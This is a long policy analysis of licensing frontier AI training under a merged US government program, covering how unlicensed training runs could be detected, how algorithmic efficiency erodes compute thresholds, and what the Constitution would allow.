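Delay would do more damage in AI than in nuclear power. Licensing two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012. In AI, a startup four months behind the frontier would fall ten months behind if it had to wait six months to start training while the program continued. Reviews could be much shorter than six months, closer to the executive order's 30 days of early access, and a startup could apply while it was still installing chips. Automatic approval after a deadline would limit the harm further, but a government that wanted to preserve the program's lead would have a reason not to include it.

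A license gives officials a valuable favor to grant or withhold, which creates a risk of arbitrary refusal. The Center for American Progress warns that, under the present informal system, a president could block one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested. In his essay for the R Street Institute, Thierer objects to nationalization because officials would have to choose which firms deserve support and which technical approaches get developed. He considers generally applicable regulation more sensible. An open license with clear standards could be consistent with that preference, but a reserved license would make those choices permanent. If the program had backed the wrong technical approach, a company such as AMI Labs, which is betting against language models, could not lawfully demonstrate the mistake at scale.

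The usual reply is to limit the government's discretion with procedural rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants a fair and clearly defined process for restricting or pausing a model. The FRONTIER Act has much of this, including written findings, a quick hearing at which the government must justify its order, and review by a federal court. The Center would add public disclosure and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

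These protections work when a judge can compare a refusal with a published standard. They would not help a company excluded by a reserved license, because the agency would be following the law when it refused. The company's only argument in court would be that Congress had no power to pass such a law.

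## Could the government detect an unlicensed training run at home?

A license requirement keeps companies out only if the government can detect those that train without a license. Frontier training is hard to hide because it needs so much hardware. A well-run training job gets about 4 × 10^14 operations a second from an Nvidia H100, the speed used in the earlier examples and 40% of the chip's rated 10^15. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) takes about 29,000 H100s.

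Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the whole run needs roughly 40 megawatts (MW). The table repeats the calculation for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation older than the Vera Rubin chips Nvidia now sells. A Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the same precision and draws about 2 kilowatts.

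| Run of 100 days | H100 chips | Power | Blackwell chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | 1,200 | 2.3 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | 11,600 | 23 MW |
| 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok-3) | 133,000 | 186 MW | 53,000 | 106 MW |

xAI had between 100,000 and 200,000 H100s in Memphis while it trained Grok-3, so the last row is about right. Some developers now train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles a chip's speed and would halve every figure in the table.

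A startup would struggle to assemble the 29,000 chips needed for a 10^26-operation run, but they are a small share of the industry's supply. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, so the run would occupy about one in 540 of them. Epoch also estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could sustain about 3 × 10^20 training operations a second, enough to finish the run in under four days. Officials could therefore miss a run at such a site even if they knew all about the site itself.

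### Chip sales

A developer has to obtain chips before it can train, so sales records could give the government its earliest warning. They show who bought chips and how many, and a registry would add where the chips are and who owns them after a resale. Nvidia and its smaller rivals hold these records, as do the server makers and distributors that handle much of Nvidia's output. Google and Amazon design their own chips and mostly use them or rent them out, so many of those chips never appear in sales records.

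A purchase of 29,000 chips would attract attention, but it wouldn't show that the buyer planned to train a model, because companies also buy chips by the thousand to run finished models for customers or to recommend products. A registry with a low threshold would produce far more false leads. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a proposed international agreement that would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. That is the capacity of two ordinary AI servers, so the list would include many university departments.

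Records of first sales also go out of date. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed design for monitoring training, Shavit (2023) noted that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, Nvidia could have recorded every sale to Megaspeed correctly and still not have known who was using the chips.

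No federal register lists the AI chips that stay in the United States, though Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the Chip Security Act by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose consent the act needed agreed to keep it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defense bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

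The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The committee text of March 2026 gives the department up to a year to do this, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). An earlier draft, from the House Rules Committee (2025), would accept audits, certification by an American company that it still controls the chips, or a check in which a trusted server contacts each chip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a few thousandths of a second must be fairly close to the server. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits when inspections ought to be unannounced.

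Nvidia and other companies once called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require foreign neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to install software that can report where Nvidia's processors are. The same software could presumably track chips in the United States, but the act would not require this.

### Cloud customers

A startup that rents chips from a cloud company leaves a record there. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that cloud companies already hold most of the data they would need to help regulate AI. They know customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, as well as how many chips of each type a customer rents and for how long. A customer can give false personal details but can hardly alter the billing record, because the provider creates it.

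Billing records are enough to clear most customers without inspecting their code. A company that rents 5,000 H100s for 100 days could perform at most 8.6 × 10^25 operations, even if it used 8-bit numbers and the chips always ran at their rated speed, so it cannot have completed a 10^26-operation training run on those chips. The calculation is less useful for larger customers. One that uses 30,000 chips all year to answer users' questions would exceed the threshold by this calculation without training anything. Each provider also sees only how its customers use its own chips, so Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form that a regulator can add up.

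In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The department hadn't finished the rule when President Biden left office. The rule rested partly on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so the later repeal of Biden's AI order did not remove its whole legal basis. Even in final form, it would not have covered an American startup. In November 2026 the department issued a separate rule that, according to Eastland, takes a first step toward blocking Chinese companies from clusters that could train advanced models. Providers presumably have to check who their large customers are to obey it, but the government doesn't learn from those checks what the American customers are training.

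Developers have to report less than they did two years ago. Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and owners to report clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. That speed is equivalent to 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, so the owner of a 29,000-H100 cluster would not have had to report it, but its user would still have had to report the run. No federal requirement has replaced either one. The state laws largely rely on developers to recognize that they are covered.

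The signatories of the White House Accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A merger would absorb most of these companies. The auditors would not see a training run at a startup that hadn't signed.

### Data centers

A company that builds its own data center avoids the cloud providers but still has to deal with other organizations that keep records. The local utility has to agree to supply the power. Local governments issue building permits, and environmental agencies usually have to approve large backup generators. On 3 December, Trump signed a law that directs federal regulators to make new data centers either pay for the extra electricity demand they create or build their own supply (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill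 to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). The law is meant to protect household electricity bills, but the paperwork could also help the government track new sites.

Anyone can learn a good deal about large data centers without access to these records. Epoch AI follows the construction of the largest ones through satellite photographs, permits and company announcements. It estimates a site's power partly from the number and size of its cooling units, which are visible from above. Rahman concludes that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data center, because it takes up too much space and uses too much power.

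That is convincing for the largest sites. When Epoch wrote *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, xAI's Colossus had reached 350 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site 240 MW. But a run that just exceeds 10^26 FLOP needs 40 MW or less, and many commercial data centers use that much. A run at 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the superintelligence bill from Sanders and Casar, needs 4 MW or less, comparable to a factory or a large hospital. A satellite search for sites of that size would turn up far too many buildings to investigate.

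Satellite images and power contracts also show how much computing capacity a data center has, but not what it is used for. If Meta kept some of its chips after a merger, a data center training an unlicensed model would look the same from above as one ranking advertisements.

### Records of what the chips are doing

An observer can tell training from other work only by monitoring the chips in operation. During frontier pre-training, thousands of chips stay busy at a nearly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send or receive little over the outside internet. The six cloud companies that described their practices to Heim and colleagues often collect measurements of this kind of activity already to improve their services.

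Software can learn to recognize the patterns. Classifiers trained on records from an MIT supercomputer distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are frontier training runs. If the software misjudges 5% of the frontier runs and 5% of the other jobs, it will flag nine or ten frontier runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six reports will concern innocent customers. Heim and colleagues propose reducing the number of false reports by asking customers to declare what they plan to run and following up when the measurements don't match.

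A developer that owns its data center would hold these records itself. Heim and colleagues would impose the same duties on such companies, but the government would then be relying on a suspect's own data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose a power meter outside the operator's control. During pre-training, all the chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving a finished model to customers produces no steady rhythm because requests arrive irregularly. A meter would have to take at least two readings a second to detect the training rhythm. Utilities typically record a commercial customer's use only every 15 minutes.

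In simulations, the method recognized training in at least 96% of five-minute recordings when the operator wasn't trying to hide it. It gave a false alarm in 1% of recordings without a large run, or about three a day at a site with no such run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined a full day's recordings into one test, which gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The most effective disguise they tried went undetected for a day in 13% of runs. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more compute.

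These results come from a mathematical model of a data center, not from measurements at a real one. Some legitimate work, such as running a model on large batches of test questions, can produce a similar rhythm. The method also can't reliably determine how large a run is. A licensing law with a threshold would allow runs below it, and each of those could set off the same alarm as an illegal run.

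Reinforcement learning is even harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of this phase generating attempts at a task, as it does for paying customers. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, generating the attempts took four times as much compute as learning from them, according to Epoch AI. As developers shift effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning, a growing share of training will look like ordinary use.

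### Verification built into chips

Chips could keep records of their own activity, so that the government would not have to infer it from outside. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in that chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors then pick chips at random and check whether each saved copy matches a declared run, if necessary by repeating a short stretch of the training. A copy that matches no transcript suggests an undeclared run.

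Inspectors wouldn't have to examine many chips. If a run used a fraction f of a company's chips and they inspected n at random, the chance of choosing at least one that took part would be

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Inspecting 44 randomly chosen chips would give a 99% chance of detecting a run that used a tenth of a company's chips. The required sample hardly grows with the number of chips a company owns, so the method would suit a firm such as Meta, which has hundreds of thousands. But inspectors have to know about all the chips to draw a fair sample, which is why Shavit also wants to track the chip supply.

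The chip owner would hold the logs and the transcripts. To protect secrets, inspectors would mostly compare hashes, short codes that change if a file changes but don't reveal its contents. An honest company could fail an inspection because it had lost records. Repeating a run on different hardware also seldom gives exactly the same weights, so inspectors would have to allow for small differences.

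Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems, and much of the newer work is also at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record a declared cluster's network traffic, so that an inspector could check the work without trusting the cluster's chips. The design relies on other methods to find undeclared chips. Even if Nvidia added training logs to its next generation of chips, millions of older chips without them would remain in use for years. On-chip verification would therefore be more useful for catching licensed companies that exceeded their permits than for finding a company the government didn't know about.

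### Training spread over many sites

Most of these methods work best when a run takes place in a single data center. Large companies are starting to link several of their own data centers, while smaller groups pool computers over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats these as separate developments, and linked data centers are much less of a problem for detection. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, each of which would average over 800 MW, more than twice the 350 MW of Colossus.

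Pooled training runs have so far been small. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest runs in Epoch AI's December 2025 review reached about 6 × 10^23, roughly a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant AI has since published results for a model with 72 billion weights. It used Templar, the largest active network that Epoch found, which ran at about 9 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take three and a half years, but one of 10^25 would take about four months.

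Epoch found that the compute in the largest pooled runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen this decade, because the organizers would have to recruit an enormous amount of hardware. It concludes from two other networks that pooled networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times larger. The first is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and was the largest of its kind. At its peak speed, it could have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The second is the network of computers that maintain Bitcoin, which are worth about $30 billion, enough to buy the AI chips for a frontier-scale run.

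Spreading out a run also wastes compute. In published experiments, splitting a run across eight groups of computers instead of one worsened the finished model as much as losing a third of the compute. Epoch roughly extrapolates that a run split across 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as one in a single data center to get the same result.

The most pessimistic view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is that large training runs might become physically undetectable within a decade. Epoch's figures make that seem unlikely for frontier runs, but a license would apply at a fixed threshold, and pooled networks will probably pass 10^25 FLOP long before they reach the frontier. Networks like today's recruit participants publicly, so the government could easily find them. Stopping one would be harder, because its participants may be in dozens of countries.

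Even if a private training run left little physical trace, its engineers, investors and suppliers would know something about it. A startup with 200 employees and $2 billion in funding would also find it hard to explain how it had spent the money. Rahman recommends whistleblowing and forensic accounting alongside chip tracking.

### After detection

If the company rents its chips, stopping an unlicensed run is technically easy. Heim and colleagues point out that cloud providers close customers' accounts all the time. A provider could also suspend one job, reduce the number of chips or ask the customer for an explanation. It could prevent an illegal run from starting by refusing to rent out a large cluster until the customer produced a license.

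A developer with its own data center has no such supplier. The government could order the utility to disconnect the site, but that would shut down everything else there too. It could also order the company to stop the training run and prosecute it if it refused. Seizing the chips or giving them to the merged program would raise constitutional questions.

The government might also act too late. A test that takes a day leaves plenty of time to stop a 100-day run, but a site as fast as Fairwater could finish a 10^26 run before investigators determined whether the alarm was real. Shavit notes that once an illegal run has produced a model, people can copy its weights without being detected. The large sites where runs finish fastest therefore need continuous monitoring or controls on who may start a run.

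False alarms are also expensive. A startup forced to stop a 29,000-chip run would lose about $1.4 million a day in rent at $2 per chip-hour. It could resume from a saved copy if it proved its innocence, but after a month it would have spent $42 million on idle chips and fallen a month further behind. A regulator could avoid most of this by asking for an explanation before ordering a shutdown, though that would give a guilty company a little more time.

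### Privacy and trade secrets

Checking billing records is the least intrusive way to monitor compute use, because they show how much compute a customer used but nothing about the data or the model. Heim and colleagues warn that more detailed measurements, even technical readings from the chips, might expose information about a customer's data. The size of a cluster and the timing of a run are also sensitive, because a competitor could use them to predict when a new model will come out. Heim and colleagues would limit the burden by monitoring only the few customers who use very large amounts of compute.

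The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars cloud companies that serve the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, the customer's consent or another exception, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life. A reporting scheme would therefore need an act of Congress. Foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States in response, in which case American companies would lose business and the government would get less information.

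Inspecting training transcripts would put much more at risk. A complete transcript contains almost everything a rival would need to reproduce a model, so a thief who got into the archive could steal years of work. Hashes keep the contents secret as long as everything matches, but an inspector who found a discrepancy would have to look at the underlying files.

A merger would make companies more reluctant to allow inspections, because the inspectors would work for the same government as their largest competitor. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, but Congress could give them that authority. A startup would want the licensing law to prohibit sharing anything inspectors learned with the merged program.

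## How fast does better software lower the compute an outsider needs?

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days in any year, but what a developer gets for that compute keeps improving. Researchers find better network designs, training methods and data, so a later team can match an earlier model with a smaller run. Algorithmic efficiency measures this progress by how little training compute a given capability takes. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

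C(t) = C0 / g^t,

where C0 is the compute the capability takes today. If g is 3, the requirement halves about every seven and a half months. If g is 16, it halves every three months. How long a compute threshold stays useful therefore depends on g, and estimates of g differ widely.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. The paper separates the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods, and finds that better methods halved the compute needed for a given score about every eight months. That makes g about 2.8, usually rounded to 3. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months,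 which puts g between 1.8 and 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training and ends before the first reasoning models.

A newer estimate, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, draws on a much wider range of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. They then assumed that

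capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since Meta had trained each family with a single recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better software was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

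The weak point is k, which comes from only 12 models. The first two Llama families imply yearly gains of 5x and 4x, but Llama 3.1 implies 20x, and the full uncertainty range is 1x (no gain) to 50x.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's researcher took a dozen capability levels on the Artificial Analysis index and measured how quickly the smallest training run to have reached each level shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward levels with more data was about 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, partly because each trend is based on only a handful of models. The researcher's own forecast was a 20-fold gain a year, with an 80% chance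 of a value between 2-fold and 200-fold.

In one of the better-supported trends in that data, the compute needed to roughly match the original GPT-4 fell 8.6-fold a year, or about 150-fold between March 2023 and July 2025. The trend is based on eight models released in that period.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that this method overstates progress because newer models benefit more from benchmark tuning, which also inflates open models' scores, and do more of their computation while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. Yet the commenter predicted that the compute needed to reach one particular score would fall 13-fold over the next year, compared with the MIRI researcher's prediction of 20-fold.

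Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates. Its best guess, including post-training, is that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". As a rough check, it compares OpenAI's GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025 that used about the same training compute and did far better on a broad exam. The comparison implies a yearly factor between 2 and 5. A factor of 3 is probably too low for recent years, but there is little evidence that a factor of 16 could last long.

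### Why catching up costs less

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The MIRI researcher set out to measure catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Progress at the frontier is the extent to which better software helps a developer do something new. The catch-up rate is more relevant to a merged program worried about outsiders, and there are several reasons to expect it to be faster.

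The first developer to reach a capability doesn't know how much compute it will take, so it may use far more than necessary. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in the MIRI data to reach one of the levels on the index. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Training methods had not improved that much in a week. Later developers also know the goal is achievable, as they did after OpenAI released o1.

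Distillation further reduces the compute a follower needs, because the follower can learn from a model that someone else has already trained. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

A comparison of two Alibaba models reflects several of these effects. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall about 40-fold a year. But Alibaba trained the newer model partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models. The newer model also writes much longer answers, which makes it more expensive to use despite its smaller size.

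Ho and Denain's team left out models they knew were distilled, so their estimate of 6 is a better guide to what an outsider could do without a stronger model to distill. Few outsiders would lack one while Chinese companies kept publishing weights.

### Three years under a fixed threshold

Suppose Congress required a license for runs above 10^26 FLOP because a worrying capability first appeared at that scale. The table shows how much compute the same capability would take in later years. The last two columns give the hardware needed for a 100-day run in the third year and the cost of renting it, assuming the same H100 speed and price as before.

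| Yearly gain | After 1 year (FLOP) | After 2 years | After 3 years | H100s in year 3 | Rental cost in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,070 | $5.1 million |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | $640,000 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 7 | $34,000 |

On the day the law passed, the run would take 29,000 chips and cost about $140 million. The bottom row is the least certain because it assumes a 4,096-fold improvement at a single capability level. At the 8.6-fold rate for GPT-4's level, the run would take about 45 chips in the third year. Better hardware would lower the cost further in every row. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research showing that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years.

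If Congress left the licensing threshold at 10^26, developers could almost immediately reach the capability it is meant to cover while staying below it. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a startup could do so after one year with a third of the compute that triggers a license. This would be legal, and the government would have no reason to look for the startup.

Congress could instead lower the threshold each year to keep pace. By the third year, at a gain of 3, the law would cover a run on 1,070 chips, which many AI startups could afford. At a gain of 6, it would cover a run on 130 chips, or 17 ordinary AI servers. Universities, banks and drug companies use clusters of that size, mostly for work unrelated to the capability that worried Congress. A run on seven chips would fit in a single server, which is too small even for the proposed international registry of clusters above 16 H100s.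 Detection methods that rely on buildings and power supplies would have failed long before that point, since 130 H100s draw only about 180 kilowatts.

A falling threshold would also cover many developers who couldn't reach the capability. Only a team with the best current methods could reach it with 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but every run of that size would need a license. The agency would also have to guess the annual gain, g. Researchers who study the question full time cannot rule out a gain of 3 or a gain of 16, and after three years the right threshold would be about 150 times as high at 3 as at 16.

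### The leader gains too

Cheaper training doesn't necessarily let outsiders overtake the program. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better efficiency. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect gives each developer more performance for the same money. Suppose the program trains with 10^27 FLOP and an outsider with 10^25. If methods improve sixfold in a year and both adopt them, the program's run becomes equivalent to 6 × 10^27 FLOP with the old methods and the outsider's to 6 × 10^25, so the program keeps its hundredfold advantage. At that rate, an outsider whose compute never grew would take about two years and seven months to reach the program's starting point, and the program would have advanced further by then.

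This is a good reply to the fear that efficiency alone would restart the race, although the program's advantage would shrink if the outsider's compute grew faster than its own. It is a much weaker reply if the merger is meant to keep a particular capability out of private hands. A model that can help someone design a biological weapon is still dangerous even if the program has a better one. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models for defense, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this would work everywhere, since even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one.

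The leader's advantage also shrinks for tasks with a performance ceiling. Software has recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute can hardly do better. If some military or scientific uses of AI have similar ceilings, outsiders would eventually match the program in those uses.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

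The formula C(t) = C0 / g^t assumes that better software helps small and large runs equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. The changes that helped equally at every scale added up to less than a tenfold gain. But the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with the size of the run, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range they tested.

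Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. They conclude that developers with large budgets have benefited most from better algorithms.

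The outsiders in the table use a lot of compute compared with the experiments, so this finding is less reassuring for a merged program than it sounds. Even the run on seven chips uses more than 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would get nearly the full benefit of both changes. The finding matters more for future improvements. If they help only above 10^25 FLOP, the compute an outsider needs will fall for a while and then level off.

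*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme version of this possibility:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose a capability of 10,000 takes 1,000 units of compute when A is 10. If A rises to 100, the capability takes only 100 units. Raising A further doesn't help, because T is now the smaller of the two and T × T has to equal 10,000. Better software can never bring the requirement below 100 units in this model. But the same work suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs precisely because they had more compute every year. Outsiders who couldn't get more compute would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

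Epoch AI points out that these experiments rest on very small training runs and extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude. They also leave out improvements in data, which may be the larger source of progress, as Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). In a small experiment with model designs and public datasets from different years, Patel and Han found that the newer data accounted for most of the improvement (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026). An outsider can download a public dataset such as UltraFineWeb for free. The leading companies' private data would be much harder to get, and a merger would put most of it in one place.

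### If the program stopped publishing

All the estimates come from years when developers learned much from one another. Leading companies have already become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's detailed 2019 account of GPT-2 with its 2023 report on GPT-4, which revealed almost nothing about the model's design or training. They observe that new methods now spread mainly through job changes, leaks, and independent discovery. A merger would end job changes between the leading American companies, though people could still leave the program.

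Suppose secrecy cut the outsiders' yearly software gain from 6-fold to 3-fold. After three years, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 1,070 H100s instead of 130. A 10^24 FLOP run could reach it after about four years and two months instead of two years and seven months. The program would gain about 19 months, which could be valuable, but the threshold would still fail eventually.

Compute controls might slow outsiders further. Gundlach and colleagues note that an improvement that helps only in large runs may look unimpressive in a small test, so a team without a large cluster might discard it. If American outsiders couldn't run large tests, the program would find more of these improvements than they would. But Chinese developers with large clusters could still find them, and some would probably publish what they found.

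### Compute that a pre-training threshold misses

As o1 showed, a developer can also improve results without a larger pre-training run by using more compute for inference, which is when the finished model is run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a rule of thumb that 10 times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as 10^0.7 (about 5) times as much pre-training compute. By this rule, a model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of a 10^26 threshold, would perform like one pre-trained with 10^26.8 if it were given 10,000 times the usual inference compute.

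Ord acknowledges that many methods stop helping well before a 10,000-fold increase in inference, though developers have been raising that limit. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and the user pays for it with every answer. A model with 100 billion active weights uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. With 10,000 times as much inference, one answer would take an H100 about 83 minutes and cost roughly $3, or more in practice, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training. That is cheap for someone who wants to break into one computer system, but a company that wanted a million such answers a day would need at least 58,000 H100s, twice as many as a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP.

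Developers can also use reinforcement learning to improve a model without crossing a compute threshold, depending on how the law counts it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came entirely from post-training. A threshold that counted only pre-training compute would not have distinguished between those models. California's definition avoids this by adding reinforcement learning to the total. Even then, a developer who trains an existing model to reason for longer may stay under the threshold, because that training can take very little compute, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Reinforcement learning also requires less communication between chips than pre-training, so a developer can spread it over several smaller sites.

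Ord suggests one possible fix, a lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and leave more borderline cases. Most developers now train their models to reason, so the lower threshold would apply to nearly everyone. Like the higher threshold, it would also become outdated as methods improved.

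Congress could try to count inference directly, but then the same weights might be legal for one user and illegal for another. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but need to be supplemented with rules for inference. To enforce such rules, a merged program would have to monitor everyone who rented enough chips to run a strong open-weight model at length, including businesses that had never trained a model.

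## What would the US Constitution allow?

A merger would combine three acts that American law treats separately: taking over existing companies, forbidding anyone else to train frontier models, and stopping people from publishing models or methods. Congress could probably take over the companies if it paid their owners, and could probably forbid others to train frontier models with a clearly written law. It would have much more trouble banning publication generally. A president acting alone could legally do far less, though judges might need months to stop one who went further.

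### Seizing a company without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president needs authority from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that commanding the armed forces did not entitle Truman to take over factories at home.

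Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. He put Truman's seizure in the weakest group because it was inconsistent with three laws Congress had already passed on the subject. Black also noted in the majority opinion that Congress had rejected a proposal in 1947 to let the government seize plants in emergencies.

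A president who seized OpenAI by executive order would be in a similar position. The original Defense Production Act of 1950 included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Two narrower seizure powers remain. In wartime, or when war is imminent, the president can take over a factory whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military supplies. The military draft law has a similar provision that also applies in peacetime. Congress wrote both for plants that manufacture goods. The government could argue that a data center is a plant and a model is its product, but a laboratory could prevent the seizure by filling the order.

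The president's lawyers would have one useful precedent. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered World War II, President Roosevelt seized a California aircraft factory to end a strike. Jackson defended the seizure as attorney general, and in *Youngstown* he distinguished it from Truman's partly because the factory was already working under defense contracts. Several leading AI companies also have defense contracts, but a contract to supply a model is a weak basis for taking over the whole company.

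### Paying the owners

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually award what a willing buyer would have paid, without adding any value that the property has only because the government needs it.

The government could not avoid paying compensation by leaving the existing managers in charge. In 1943 it took over coal mines to stop a national strike but let the owners' managers keep running them. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court still found that the government had taken Pewee's mine, and it upheld an award of $2,241.46 for losses from a wage increase that officials had approved.

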